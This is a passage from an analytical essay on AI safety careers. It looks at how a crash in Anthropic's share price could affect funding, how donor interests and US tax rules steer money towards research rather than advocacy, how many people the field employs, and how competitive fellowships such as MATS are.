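| No fall | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion | 11,500 |
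| Pledge loses 80%, existing donors unaffected | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 6,100 |
| Pledge loses 80%, existing donors give half as much | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion | 3,700 |
| Everyone gives 80% less | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | 2,300 |

If existing donors are unaffected, the field would still have more money after the crash than it has now. So a crash in 2027, before organisations have hired people with the new money, would mostly prevent new jobs from being created. The same crash in 2030, after the field had grown to spend $2.9 billion a year, would force it to cut almost half its spending. The risk to employees therefore grows as the boom goes on, and someone who joins at the peak is in a worse position than someone who joins now.

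Donors can limit their losses by selling shares early and holding something safer. If the cofounders sold half of their pledged shares before an 80% fall, the pledge would keep 60% of its value instead of 20%. But their lock-up may last until November 2027, so they may be unable to sell for about half of the two years Chen asked about.

A 10% chance that the pledge loses 80% of its value reduces its expected value by 8%. That is far smaller than the uncertainty about how fast donors will give, and it gives a donor or large funder planning the field's growth little reason to hold back. This average loss is less useful to an employee, who has only one job and either keeps it or loses it.

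### Is this time different?

Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, called Anthropic's shares potentially the largest concentration of wealth tied to effective altruism since FTX. People who expect the money to last point out that the two fortunes have very different origins. FTX collapsed within days because it had misused its customers' deposits, and its creditors could then try to recover grants it had made. Anthropic sells a product to willing customers. If its share price falls, shareholders lose money but gain no claim on grants that donors have already paid. This argument addresses the worry that organisations will have to return grants better than the worry that next year's grants won't arrive.

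The stock market listing also helps, because Anthropic must now publish accounts and sceptical investors have a financial reason to study them. Nobody studied FTX's accounts properly. In a LessWrong discussion three days before Chen's post, Nathan Young argued that Coefficient should have set aside money to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, however awkward that would have been. But a public share price can fall very quickly, even for an established company. Alphabet had been listed and profitable for two decades before its largest one-day fall.

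The funders' money now comes from a different source, but their habits may have changed less. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, sensed a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. Young had heard that groups of friends used to perform for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor had favoured people they found attractive. Chen replied that funders' larger mistake in that period was missing good projects. Both could be right, but hearsay about a few regrantors is weak evidence about how stable today's grants are.

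Another reply is that the older donors remain. Good Ventures survived the crash of 2022, and its grants for AI safety later grew far beyond their old level. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role. Todd's figures suggest that many AI safety organisations still relied heavily on one funder in 2025, either because they had not learned this lesson or because they had found no other funders to ask.

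Older donors may also be spending more now because they expect new donors to follow. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes the funder's increased giving to global health as "a temporary surge", partly meant to smooth funding until new donors arrive. That statement doesn't cover AI safety, but Alexander Berger has said that Coefficient as a whole might spend faster for the same reason, and if the new donors gave much less than expected, it would eventually have to slow down. Existing donors' grants are therefore not fully independent of what new donors give.

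80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects. This delay could make jobs safer if donors have sold their shares and moved the cash into donor-advised funds, because the money would be spread over more years. But if the money is still in Anthropic shares, a longer delay just gives the price more time to fall.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be "worth much less in that world". If AI companies lost most of their value because progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and the field would have more time. Losing funding would then harm people working in the field more than the public they are trying to protect.

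This reply works only for some crashes. AI companies could also lose their value because competitors copy their models cheaply, because borrowing becomes expensive, or because a government acts against one of them. Chen gave the example of a government shutting Anthropic down in favour of a rival's system. AI would not necessarily become safer in any of these cases, and a world with many cheap and powerful models might need more safety work than ours does. The reply also doesn't help people who work on pandemics or nuclear war, because their funding could fall with AI shares while the risks they work on stayed the same.

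### What one person can do about it

The possibility of a crash in funding is a reason to avoid moves that are hard to undo, but a fairly weak reason to avoid the field. A software engineer who spends two years at a safety nonprofit can usually go back to industry, but a doctor who leaves specialist training may have to compete for a place again. Someone who moves abroad on a visa tied to one employer could lose the right to stay if the job ends, and someone who leaves a company shortly before receiving shares forfeits them.

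People can often make a career move easier to reverse in advance. A teacher can ask for a year's unpaid leave, a doctoral student can pause a degree, and the law student in the FTX case might have asked the firm to defer its offer. Savings that cover six months of living costs also matter more in this field than in most, because after a funding crash many people with similar experience would be looking for work at the same time.

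Applicants can learn a lot about the risk by asking how the employer is funded. Suppose two nonprofits each have $1.5 million in the bank and spend $1.5 million a year, all funded by grants. One gets 80% of its income from a single funder, and the other gets 20% from each of five. If the largest funder leaves, the first nonprofit has to draw $1.2 million a year from its savings, which run out in 15 months. The second has to draw $300,000 a year and can last five years. But if all five of its funders hold mostly AI shares and stop giving at the same time, the second can last only 12 months. The number of funders is therefore useful only if applicants also know where the funders' money comes from.

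Useful questions for an employer include:

- How many months could you pay everyone, including the people you plan to hire this year, if no new grant arrived?
- How much of that money is in the bank, and how much has a funder only promised?
- What share of your income comes from the largest funder, when does that grant end, and when will you know about renewal?
- If AI companies lost most of their value, which of your funders could still pay?
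- What notice and severance would I get if you had to close my post?

A director who has thought about runway can answer most of these questions in a few minutes. A new organisation may have bad answers and still be worth joining, particularly if the applicant can afford a gap in income. Vague answers are a worse sign, because a director who doesn't know when the money runs out can't give staff much warning.

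For people who live on individual grants, when the money arrives matters as well as how much they get. If the funder might run out of money, a year's grant paid in advance is much safer than the same grant paid in quarterly instalments. Waiting for the first payment before resigning from another job is also safer, because in 2022 grants could be approved in a day and some grantees were never paid.

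## The case that donors' interests will shape the field

Donors who pay grants on time and for years still have opinions about what the work should be. Some people who worry about AI expect the new donors' opinions to determine which jobs exist and what the people in them feel free to say. They are mostly thinking of Anthropic's founders and staff, whose wealth is largely in the company's shares.

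One critic made this case on the EA Forum in spring 2026, replying to a writer who had urged the field to prepare for Anthropic's listing. The critic argued that people who got rich at Anthropic tend to assume that researchers can solve alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) within a few years, given enough talent and money. They also tend to assume that building more capable models helps by showing researchers how such systems work. Donors with these beliefs will fund technical research, but will see much less point in funding strict regulation, an international halt to development or campaigns that turn the public against AI companies. The critic expected the money to fund large numbers of researchers whose work reassures politicians while the companies race ahead, and to squeeze out people who consider Anthropic as reckless as its rivals.

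The writer agreed that Anthropic money would go overwhelmingly to technical research, and regretted this because political advocacy already gets so little, but still thought alignment research was worth funding, even if nobody knows whether the problem is solvable. So the two sides largely agreed about which jobs the money will create, despite disagreeing about whether the research does harm.

Shares can affect donors' judgement even if the donors aren't selfish. Suppose an early Anthropic employee sets aside $5 million of shares for charity, which the company's three-to-one match turns into $20 million. If a campaign to pause AI development succeeded and the share price halved, the employee's chosen charities would lose $10 million. The employee therefore has an unselfish reason to hope that a pause is a bad idea. One Anthropic employee has publicly accepted that pledged shares are a source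 of bias, but didn't think personal wealth had much effect on their own views.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that donors' interests can shape the field without anyone planning it. ("Moloch" is slang for a bad outcome of many people's separately reasonable choices.) Anthropic's staff share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their gifts may lean the same way overall even if some fund its critics.

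Transformer expected much the same pattern in March. It thought the money would probably go to nonprofits that test AI models, do alignment research or design practical rules for companies. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were unlikely to get much. But Transformer didn't expect groups that lobby for less regulation to benefit either. Donors who cared only about the share price would fund those groups, so the new donors' giving probably depends on their beliefs as well as their shares.

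Another critic expects most of the gifts to pay for inoffensive research that AI companies were already doing. If so, a researcher hired with the money could do excellent work and still make little difference, because a company would have paid for something similar anyway.

Critics outside the movement object to the donors' power as well as their priorities. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) argues that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their riches should go, and sees little difference between their giving and other rich people's pet causes. More money for advocacy would satisfy the critic on the EA Forum but not Shultz, because the same few people would still decide where the money goes.

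### What the law lets each donor pay for

American tax law pushes money towards research, whatever donors want. Research groups and training programmes are usually 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct their gifts to these charities from their taxable income, so taxpayers in effect pay part of each gift. In return, the law forbids the charities to support or oppose candidates for office and limits how much they can lobby on legislation.

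A private foundation such as Good Ventures faces tighter rules and can't fund election campaigns at all. It can pay for a campaigning group's non-partisan work only if it follows a special procedure for monitoring the grant. Most foundations have avoided this by funding ordinary charities instead.

Campaigning groups are often 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby without limit. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that they may also back candidates as long as this isn't their main activity, which usually means keeping it below half of their spending. Donors get no tax deduction for gifts to these groups or to political campaigns.

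| Source of money | Research | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Very little | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Very little | No |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Company has ruled it out | Company has ruled it out |
| A person's own money | Yes | Yes, without a deduction | Yes, without a deduction and with a cap on gifts to candidates |

Anthropic matches only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, probably because staff give through donor-advised funds, which belong to such charities and have to follow the same rules. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company will add about $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. By that estimate, about 70% of the programme's money depends on the match.

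Employees who want to fund campaigning also give up a tax advantage. A donor who gives shares to charity can deduct the shares' full market value and never pays tax on the gain, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire*. As a rough example, suppose an early employee gives $1 million in shares to a research charity. The deduction saves up to $350,000 in federal income tax, so the gift costs the employee about $650,000, and the match raises it to $4 million. A campaigning group would receive only $650,000 for the same cost to the employee.

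The employee would prefer the campaigning group only if they thought a dollar of campaigning did six times as much good as a dollar of research. A more recent hire, whose gifts Anthropic matches one to one, would have to think it did three times as much. Some people do believe in differences this large. In a comment under *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, wrote that some gifts to politicians and political committees seem five times as good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The Anthropic employee who wrote about bias had pledged half of their shares to 501(c)(3) charities and now wonders whether that was a mistake, since political giving might be worth more than the match and the tax savings.

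A charity that keeps donated shares may also have no say in how the company behaves. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities with Anthropic shares have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The charities still have a financial interest in the company's success.

### Fewer jobs in campaigning than in research

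In 2025, far more funding went to training people than to lobbying. Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS and about $26 million to BlueDot Impact, which both train people. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, then one of the main safety groups lobbying in Washington, spent $310,000 on lobbying. At $250,000 per job, that would pay for one person for a year, while the MATS grant would pay for about 160. The comparison is a little unfair because campaigning groups do more than lobby. But eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying that year.

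Advocates sometimes exaggerate the gap. One count found only three policy grants among the 158 AI grants that Coefficient listed for 2025, but it relied on a search for the word "policy". A reader quickly named five more worth over $1 million each, including grants to the research centre GovAI and the think tank Center for a New American Security. Most of the recipients study or report on policy and don't lobby for particular laws, so people who want to write policy papers have a fair choice of employers, but would-be lobbyists have very few. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts reported finding only one or two suitable vacancies in six to twelve months.

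The law only partly explains why advocacy groups lack funding. MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade Research do public advocacy as 501(c)(3) charities, so foundations can legally fund them. One donor who has studied these groups thinks all of them are short of money except perhaps MIRI, because most big funders dislike this kind of work. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, has closed. According to a sympathetic account, it closed because of its own hiring mistakes and because funders held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard.

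Advocates did find much more money for the 2026 elections. Public First Action's leader said early in the year that the group had raised nearly $50 million. Anthropic (2026) has given it $40 million in two gifts, but doesn't allow the group to use either to influence elections. The restriction on the first gift came out only when Transformer asked about it, after many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for election advertising. At that point the three super PACs allied with the group had spent just $3.48 million. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.)

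By October the safety side looked stronger. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described pro-safety committees as a major funding force. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, Public First had just given another $3 million to a committee backing the Californian candidate Scott Wiener, and Guardrails Alliance had raised $1.65 million. Leading the Future, the main committee opposing AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter. It had still spent $28.4 million, more than three times those three sums combined, though they don't cover everything the safety side raised. Leading the Future had once claimed to have raised $125 million, but its spending and remaining cash came to only about $50 million.

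Advocates can raise large sums for elections, but this is only weak evidence that they can offer careers, because election committees spend heavily on advertising and need far fewer staff after the vote. A donor who gave $100,000 to defeat a candidate won't necessarily pay a lobbyist's salary after the election.

### The 2022 argument about easy money

Many of these worries predate Anthropic's wealth. In 2022, when FTX money was arriving, members of the effective altruism movement debated on the EA Forum whether the money would make them wasteful, dishonest with themselves and attractive to the wrong people. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, the philosopher William MacAskill took most of these worries seriously but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little.

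MacAskill contrasted the new wealth with 2013, when about a dozen people worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent, ate baguettes and hummus every day, and could expect a starting salary of £15,000. Low pay helped to show who was sincere. Someone who lives on rice and beans and gives money away probably means it, but outsiders can't easily judge the motives of someone who flies business class. However, low pay also kept out able people who wanted a normal standard of living, and MacAskill was glad that the movement could now attract them.

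AI safety organisations now face the same trade-off. One that pays technology salaries can hire engineers who would never have accepted low pay and a basement office, but it will find it harder to tell which of them would stay if the pay fell. Well-paid staff also have more to lose by annoying a funder.

MacAskill worried that mediocre projects could keep "limping on" if money was easy to get, because bad nonprofits don't go bankrupt the way bad companies do. MacAskill wanted funders to refuse renewals and everyone to praise people who close failing projects. The example given was No Lean Season, a development charity that shut down and published its reasons after a trial found less benefit than it had hoped for. This advice is hard on staff, who may lose their jobs when a funder follows it.

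MacAskill also feared that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funding, but thought deference to people with a reputation for being clever was probably a bigger problem. The proposed remedy was more funders. MacAskill pointed to the Future Fund's regrantors, outsiders it allowed to choose grants. But they were all giving away FTX money, so the scheme brought in more opinions without making grantees less dependent on one fortune.

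MacAskill's essay shows how easily people can treat a donor's wealth as evidence that their own plans are working. MacAskill calculated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion at a cost of about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1, and used this to argue for spending more on recruitment. The fortunes of Sam Bankman-Fried and another FTX founder, which MacAskill put at about $30 billion together, could account for nearly all of the total, and they were gone within months. MacAskill did say that FTX might crash and that the return would still be good without it. Plenty of professional investors also misjudged FTX, so the mistake doesn't prove that the money had distorted anyone's thinking.

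### Grantees who criticise and donors who fund them

People who are less worried about donors' influence point out that many grantees openly criticise AI companies. Transformer's largest funder, for example, is Coefficient, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Yet Transformer revealed the limits on Anthropic's political gift, which embarrassed both the company and the campaigners it supports. Its reporting also seems to have contributed to a revolt by OpenAI's staff that led the company's president, Greg Brockman, to withdraw a $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

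Groups that hope for Anthropic money risk little by attacking OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so their criticism of OpenAI is weak evidence of independence from donors. Transformer's story about Anthropic's gift is better evidence. But Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses donations from leading AI companies and currently from their employees too, so we can infer little from its independence about how groups that accept such money will behave.

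Other organisations differ in whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is usually stricter than this in practice. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. In March the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' staff. The strictest organisations will probably gain the least from Anthropic's listing, so jobs may grow fastest at groups with fewer safeguards against donors' influence.

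Anthropic's policy requires reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision and is married to Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei, has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. He still expects most of Anthropic's staff to keep their pledges, and would be very enthusiastic if they used the money to improve their own industry.

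Anthropic's public position also counts against the most sweeping version of the worry. In July the company called for governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models and to fine companies that break safety rules. Critics accuse it of lobbying to weaken earlier bills, and rules that bind every company might suit Anthropic better than rules that bind only the careful ones. But $40 million is a lot to spend on a policy it didn't want. That sum is less impressive beside the company's other recent commitments, which include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help those organisations use AI.

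Individuals can fund work that foundations avoid. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) describes one donor's decision to give to policy and advocacy because they are much more neglected than technical research. Jaan Tallinn's giving is harder to explain by financial interest. He was an early investor in Anthropic but is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the few large funders that advocates regard as friendly.

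More donors should help too, if they decide independently. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a controversial campaign, the chance that at least one of five independent funders backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five follow the same adviser, it is still 10%. Coefficient has itself asked for more funders to correct its blind spots, and Pollard quotes Alexander Berger saying at a public discussion in July that there is a great deal of room for other organisations and approaches. Hundreds of new donors from one company might still make fairly similar choices, particularly if they use the same few advisers.

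### What would show influence

A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a funder is biased or just thinks the project is bad. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder with no shares in any AI company might also reject PauseAI if it thought protests don't work. Many people joined Anthropic because they already believed in technical research, so their gifts could favour research even if their shares became worthless. Advocates face the same shortage of jobs whatever the donors' reasons, but the reasons matter more for the field, because a donor who is honestly mistaken may change their mind if given better evidence.

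A funder could test itself for bias by giving old applications to outside reviewers, with the applicants' names and their views on a pause removed as far as possible. If the reviewers rated campaigns it had rejected as highly as the research it had funded, that would suggest bias, though not necessarily financial bias. Nobody has published such a test. Independent research on grantmakers is rare, and one researcher who looked for studies of biosecurity funders found only three from the past seven years.

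Outsiders could look for donors' influence in what grantees publish. If groups that accept money from Anthropic's staff became less critical of Anthropic but not of OpenAI or Google, while groups that refuse the money didn't change, the money would be the most likely cause. Researchers could compare what the groups publish before and after the lock-up ends in spring 2027, provided they record what the groups are saying now. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* also makes testable predictions, but most of the money they concern hasn't moved yet.

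Even these tests would miss people who censor themselves or leave. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that organisations may be less than honest when they pitch to Anthropic's staff, although grantees in this community have been unusually frank with funders. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a PauseAI campaigner gives up on persuading effective altruists, considering them too invested in the idea that companies like Anthropic are helping. If enough people like this go elsewhere, the field could lose its critics even if no funder ever rejects one.

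So far, there is good evidence that research gets far more money than campaigning, and fairly good evidence that tax law and Anthropic's match widen the gap. There is almost no direct evidence that donors' shares have changed a grant decision or softened a report. Applicants can learn more about a particular employer by asking whether it takes money from AI companies' staff, whether funders see its reports before publication, and what happened the last time it criticised a funder.

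## How many jobs there are and who gets them

Most applicants don't get far enough in the hiring process to ask an employer about its donors. AI safety is a small profession that many people want to join, so a newcomer's chances depend on how many others apply as well as on funding.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, is the source of the usual estimate that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. It lists 70 technical organisations and 49 that do policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese guessed how many people worked at each one from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, which gave about 600 technical staff and 500 others.

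Readers found both overcounting and undercounting. The list included one organisation twice, gave Google DeepMind 30 safety staff when one reader thought the team had more than 40, and left out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for earlier years upwards, and inferred that the true technical figure for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher, which would put the whole field at 1,400 to 1,700 people. But a change in McAleese's method also raised the earlier figures, so the real error is probably smaller.

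In spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still called for a reliable count for that year. McAleese estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which understates past growth. His earlier count found 400 people in the whole field in 2022. Growth from 400 to 1,100 is 40% a year, though the earlier count missed some organisations. At growth rates between 21% and 40%, the field would have had roughly 1,300 to 1,550 people by autumn 2026.

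### Vacancies

The 80,000 Hours job board has the longest record of openings. The organisation's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board carried an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. Subtracting the 2023 and 2024 adverts from the 3,654 leaves about 1,750 for the last 14 months, or roughly 120 a month. If the two analyses counted the same kinds of job, advertising grew by only about 15% after 2024. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety more than tripled in 2025.

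Adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring, because one advert can cover several posts and many organisations hire people they already know. New grants also take months to lead to jobs. At least a third of the 3,654 adverts came from AI companies, public bodies and universities, where a boom in donations affects hiring mostly indirectly. The UK's AI Security Institute alone placed 215. Still, up to March 2026 there was no sign that vacancies were growing as fast as grants.

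AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to beginners, while 46% had senior titles. Just 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years.

The sample has only 69 openings, so 6% is four jobs. The site's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 39 of the 69 were at either Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, or the Center for AI Safety. Redwood Research, GovAI and two other employers were missing because their job pages have no feed that software can read.

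The figures also depend on how jobs were classified. According to *Method & limitations* (2026), a job counted as open to beginners only if its title included a word like "junior" or "intern", or if the advert asked for two years' experience or less. A recent graduate might well get a job advertised as "research engineer", which counted as neither junior nor senior. Every "manager" and "lead" counted as senior, though a young startup may give those titles to people with only a few years' experience.

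The jobs 80,000 Hours advertised in 2023 and 2024 look less senior. Most were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were for beginners or very senior people. The two sources classify jobs too differently to show whether employers have become more demanding since then. But both suggest that there are very few jobs for someone with no experience, and that a few years of good experience elsewhere make a large difference.

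This fits 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), in which several of the 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said that one to three years of relevant experience could be enough outside technical research. For preparation, the leaders recommended BlueDot's courses most often, then the Talos Fellowship in European AI policy, then MATS. They also suggested working at startups to learn operations or engineering, and strongly encouraged applicants to publish their work so that employers could see what they could do.

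80,000 Hours didn't publish how many leaders gave each answer. The leaders were also describing people they would consider, and when hundreds apply, they may hire someone with much more experience. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers answering similar questions mostly wanted people who could lead work from the start without help. An applicant could show this through years of experience or a few impressive projects.

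### Getting into a fellowship

With so few jobs open to beginners, many people try to get into a fellowship first. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). An AI model first screened out the weakest tenth. MATS then used AI-graded scores for research, technical and soft skills to help cut the remaining 1,991 people to 804, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as possible fellows, of whom 126 got offers and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

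MATS would have accepted only 8.6% of applicants even if it had offered places to everyone on the waiting list. To accept many more, it would have needed more mentors, or its mentors would have had to take applicants they had left unranked.

| MATS track, summer 2026 | Applicants | Offers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
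| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap. Many more people chose research than policy, but they were still at least as likely to get a place, because most of the places were in research.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Part-time programmes can be easier to get into. SPAR, which is online and unpaid, accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to someone who got in. Applicants who look only at the famous full-time programmes may therefore underestimate their chances elsewhere.

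Acceptance rates fell sharply before the latest growth in funding. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, then recovered slightly to 5.7% in 2026. Programmes have been adding places. Pivotal, another research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and one of its staff guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly constant over about two years. MATS (2026) has moved to three programmes a year. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) started its own in September. The extra money has paid for more places, but applications have grown so much that each applicant's chances have barely improved.

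A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove the standard is high. Hiring managers now complain about applications written by AI, including CVs matched so closely to the advert that applicants can't discuss the experience they list. An extra 1,000 such applications would lower the acceptance rate, but they needn't lower a good applicant's chances if selectors can still recognise good work. People who know MATS well disagree about whether its standard has risen. One of its leaders says measures of fellows' technical ability have consistently improved, while a critic thinks newer fellows understand much less about why AI might be dangerous. Both could be right, since most mentors now want people who can run experiments.

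### More fellows than jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a research fellowship in 2026, which is probably more than the field employs. Some will do two fellowships, and others will return to a degree or a job they already have, but most presumably hope to work in the field.

The table shows how many fellows the field could employ. It assumes that 1,500 people work in AI safety, that 10% leave each year, that 2,250 people finish fellowships, and that fellows get every vacancy.

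| Growth in staff over the year | Vacancies | Largest share of fellows who could get one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 | 20% |
| 50% | 900 | 40% |
| 100% | 1,650 | 73% |

The real shares would be lower, because many vacancies require experience and some go to people who never did a fellowship. The field would have to grow by 110% in a year and hire nobody else for 80% of these fellows to get jobs.

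The most often quoted figure for the share of fellows who stay in AI safety is 80%. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. A separate count of more than 600 people from nine programmes, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats with caution, also came to about 80%. The person who did that count judged quickly from online profiles whether each job was in AI safety.

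The MATS figure depends on who answers surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control, but only 46% of former fellows had replied. If everyone who ignored the survey had left the field, the true share would be 36%. It is surely higher, since many busy researchers ignore surveys too. But people who are proud of their careers are probably more likely to reply. MATS (2026) gives this warning about its later survey of 123 former fellows and regards the results as an upper bound.

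"Working on AI safety" can also mean living on a short grant as an independent researcher or doing another fellowship. In the count of nine programmes, 11% of people had done another fellowship afterwards. The 80% figure also comes from people who finished when far fewer others were looking for the same jobs. For someone finishing a less famous, part-time programme in 2027, it seems wise to plan on a figure well below 80%. People will probably do best at programmes whose hosts are hiring. More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic fellows joined the company full time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

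Former MATS fellows most often said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, an answer 32 people gave. But 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of a fellowship's value therefore seems to come from making fellows known to employers, and that benefit should shrink as more applicants have done a fellowship.

### What ten applications are worth

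Suppose a person applies to ten fellowships that each accept 3% of applicants. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%

At 22 hours each, the ten applications take 220 hours, or five and a half weeks of full-time work.

One applicant recorded spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, including a coding test and a three-hour work test. That is on the high side, but the same person's seven applications took about 61 hours in total, so ten would take about 87 at that rate. People turned down in the first round spend even less.

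The 26% is a worse guide than the hours, because the decisions aren't independent. Selectors at different programmes look for similar things, so a weakness that sinks one application may sink them all. As an extreme example, suppose that a tenth of applicants have a 30% chance at every programme and the rest have no chance. The average acceptance rate is still 3%. A strong applicant who applies to ten programmes is then almost certain to get an offer:

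1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

Someone who doesn't know whether they are a strong applicant has a 10% chance of being one. Strong applicants have a 97% chance of an offer, so this person's chance is 10% × 97%, or just under 10%. After three rejections, their chance of being a strong applicant has fallen from 10% to less than 4%. They would do better to find out what is wrong than to send the same application a fourth time.

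Real applicants don't divide so neatly, but the person who kept the record of hours got offers from three of the seven programmes, including one that they estimate accepts only 1% of applicants. That would be very unlikely if everyone had the average chance.

Rejected applicants often find it hard to learn why they were turned down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* analysed rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them told people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. A few organisations do much better. The training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and MATS sent one person who had reached its third stage detailed comments on their work test. Someone choosing between two similar programmes has a good reason to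 apply first to the one that gives feedback.

### Prospects by type of work

The job adverts on the 80,000 Hours board show which skills employers ask for. The shares of adverts asking for each skill add up to more than 100% because some ask for several.

| Skill | Share of adverts, 2023 to 2026 | Where it is most in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | Universities, nonprofits, public bodies |
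| Policy | 24% | Public bodies, nonprofits |
| Information security | 19% | AI companies |
| Operations | 15% to 19% | Leadership posts |

Research has the most vacancies, but also the most training programmes and so the most competition. Some safety work at AI companies consists of building safety measures into products. This requires senior software engineers, and the companies MATS interviewed usually fill those jobs from their existing staff. Research skills are useful in other kinds of work too, since nearly half of the adverts that listed policy or software engineering skills also listed research skills.

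Policy has fewer training places, with perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships and a few hundred people finishing them each year. At least a few of these fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applicants, which may mean few applicants met the basic requirements. The employers MATS interviewed said many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, for example which agencies exist or how regulators make rules. People learn much of this only by working in government, so a civil servant who learns about AI may have better prospects than an AI researcher who has only read about government.

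Information security looks the most promising for people who already have the skills. Nearly half of the adverts from AI companies asked for them, and very few fellowships teach them. But companies pay for most of these jobs, so growth in donations does little to help this group. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports uncertainty about how demand will change as AI models become better at security work.

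The market for operations jobs is the most confusing. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Employers still leave such posts open for months. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage, which is hard to explain if good candidates are simply scarce. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Outsiders have the best chance in finance and law, where employers care less about knowledge of AI safety than when hiring programme managers, but only about 1% of adverts asked for either skill.

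Grantmaking is severely short of people but has very few jobs. Doubling the whole profession would create 30 to 60 posts, fewer than the places MATS offers in a single round. Beginners sometimes get grantmaking jobs, but a person who plans only for grantmaking is relying on a few hiring rounds.

All of these counts concern AI, so the odds may differ for people interested in pandemics or nuclear war. Biosecurity now has a little more room for newcomers, since MATS added a biosecurity track to its autumn 2026 programme.

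### Pay, place and citizenship

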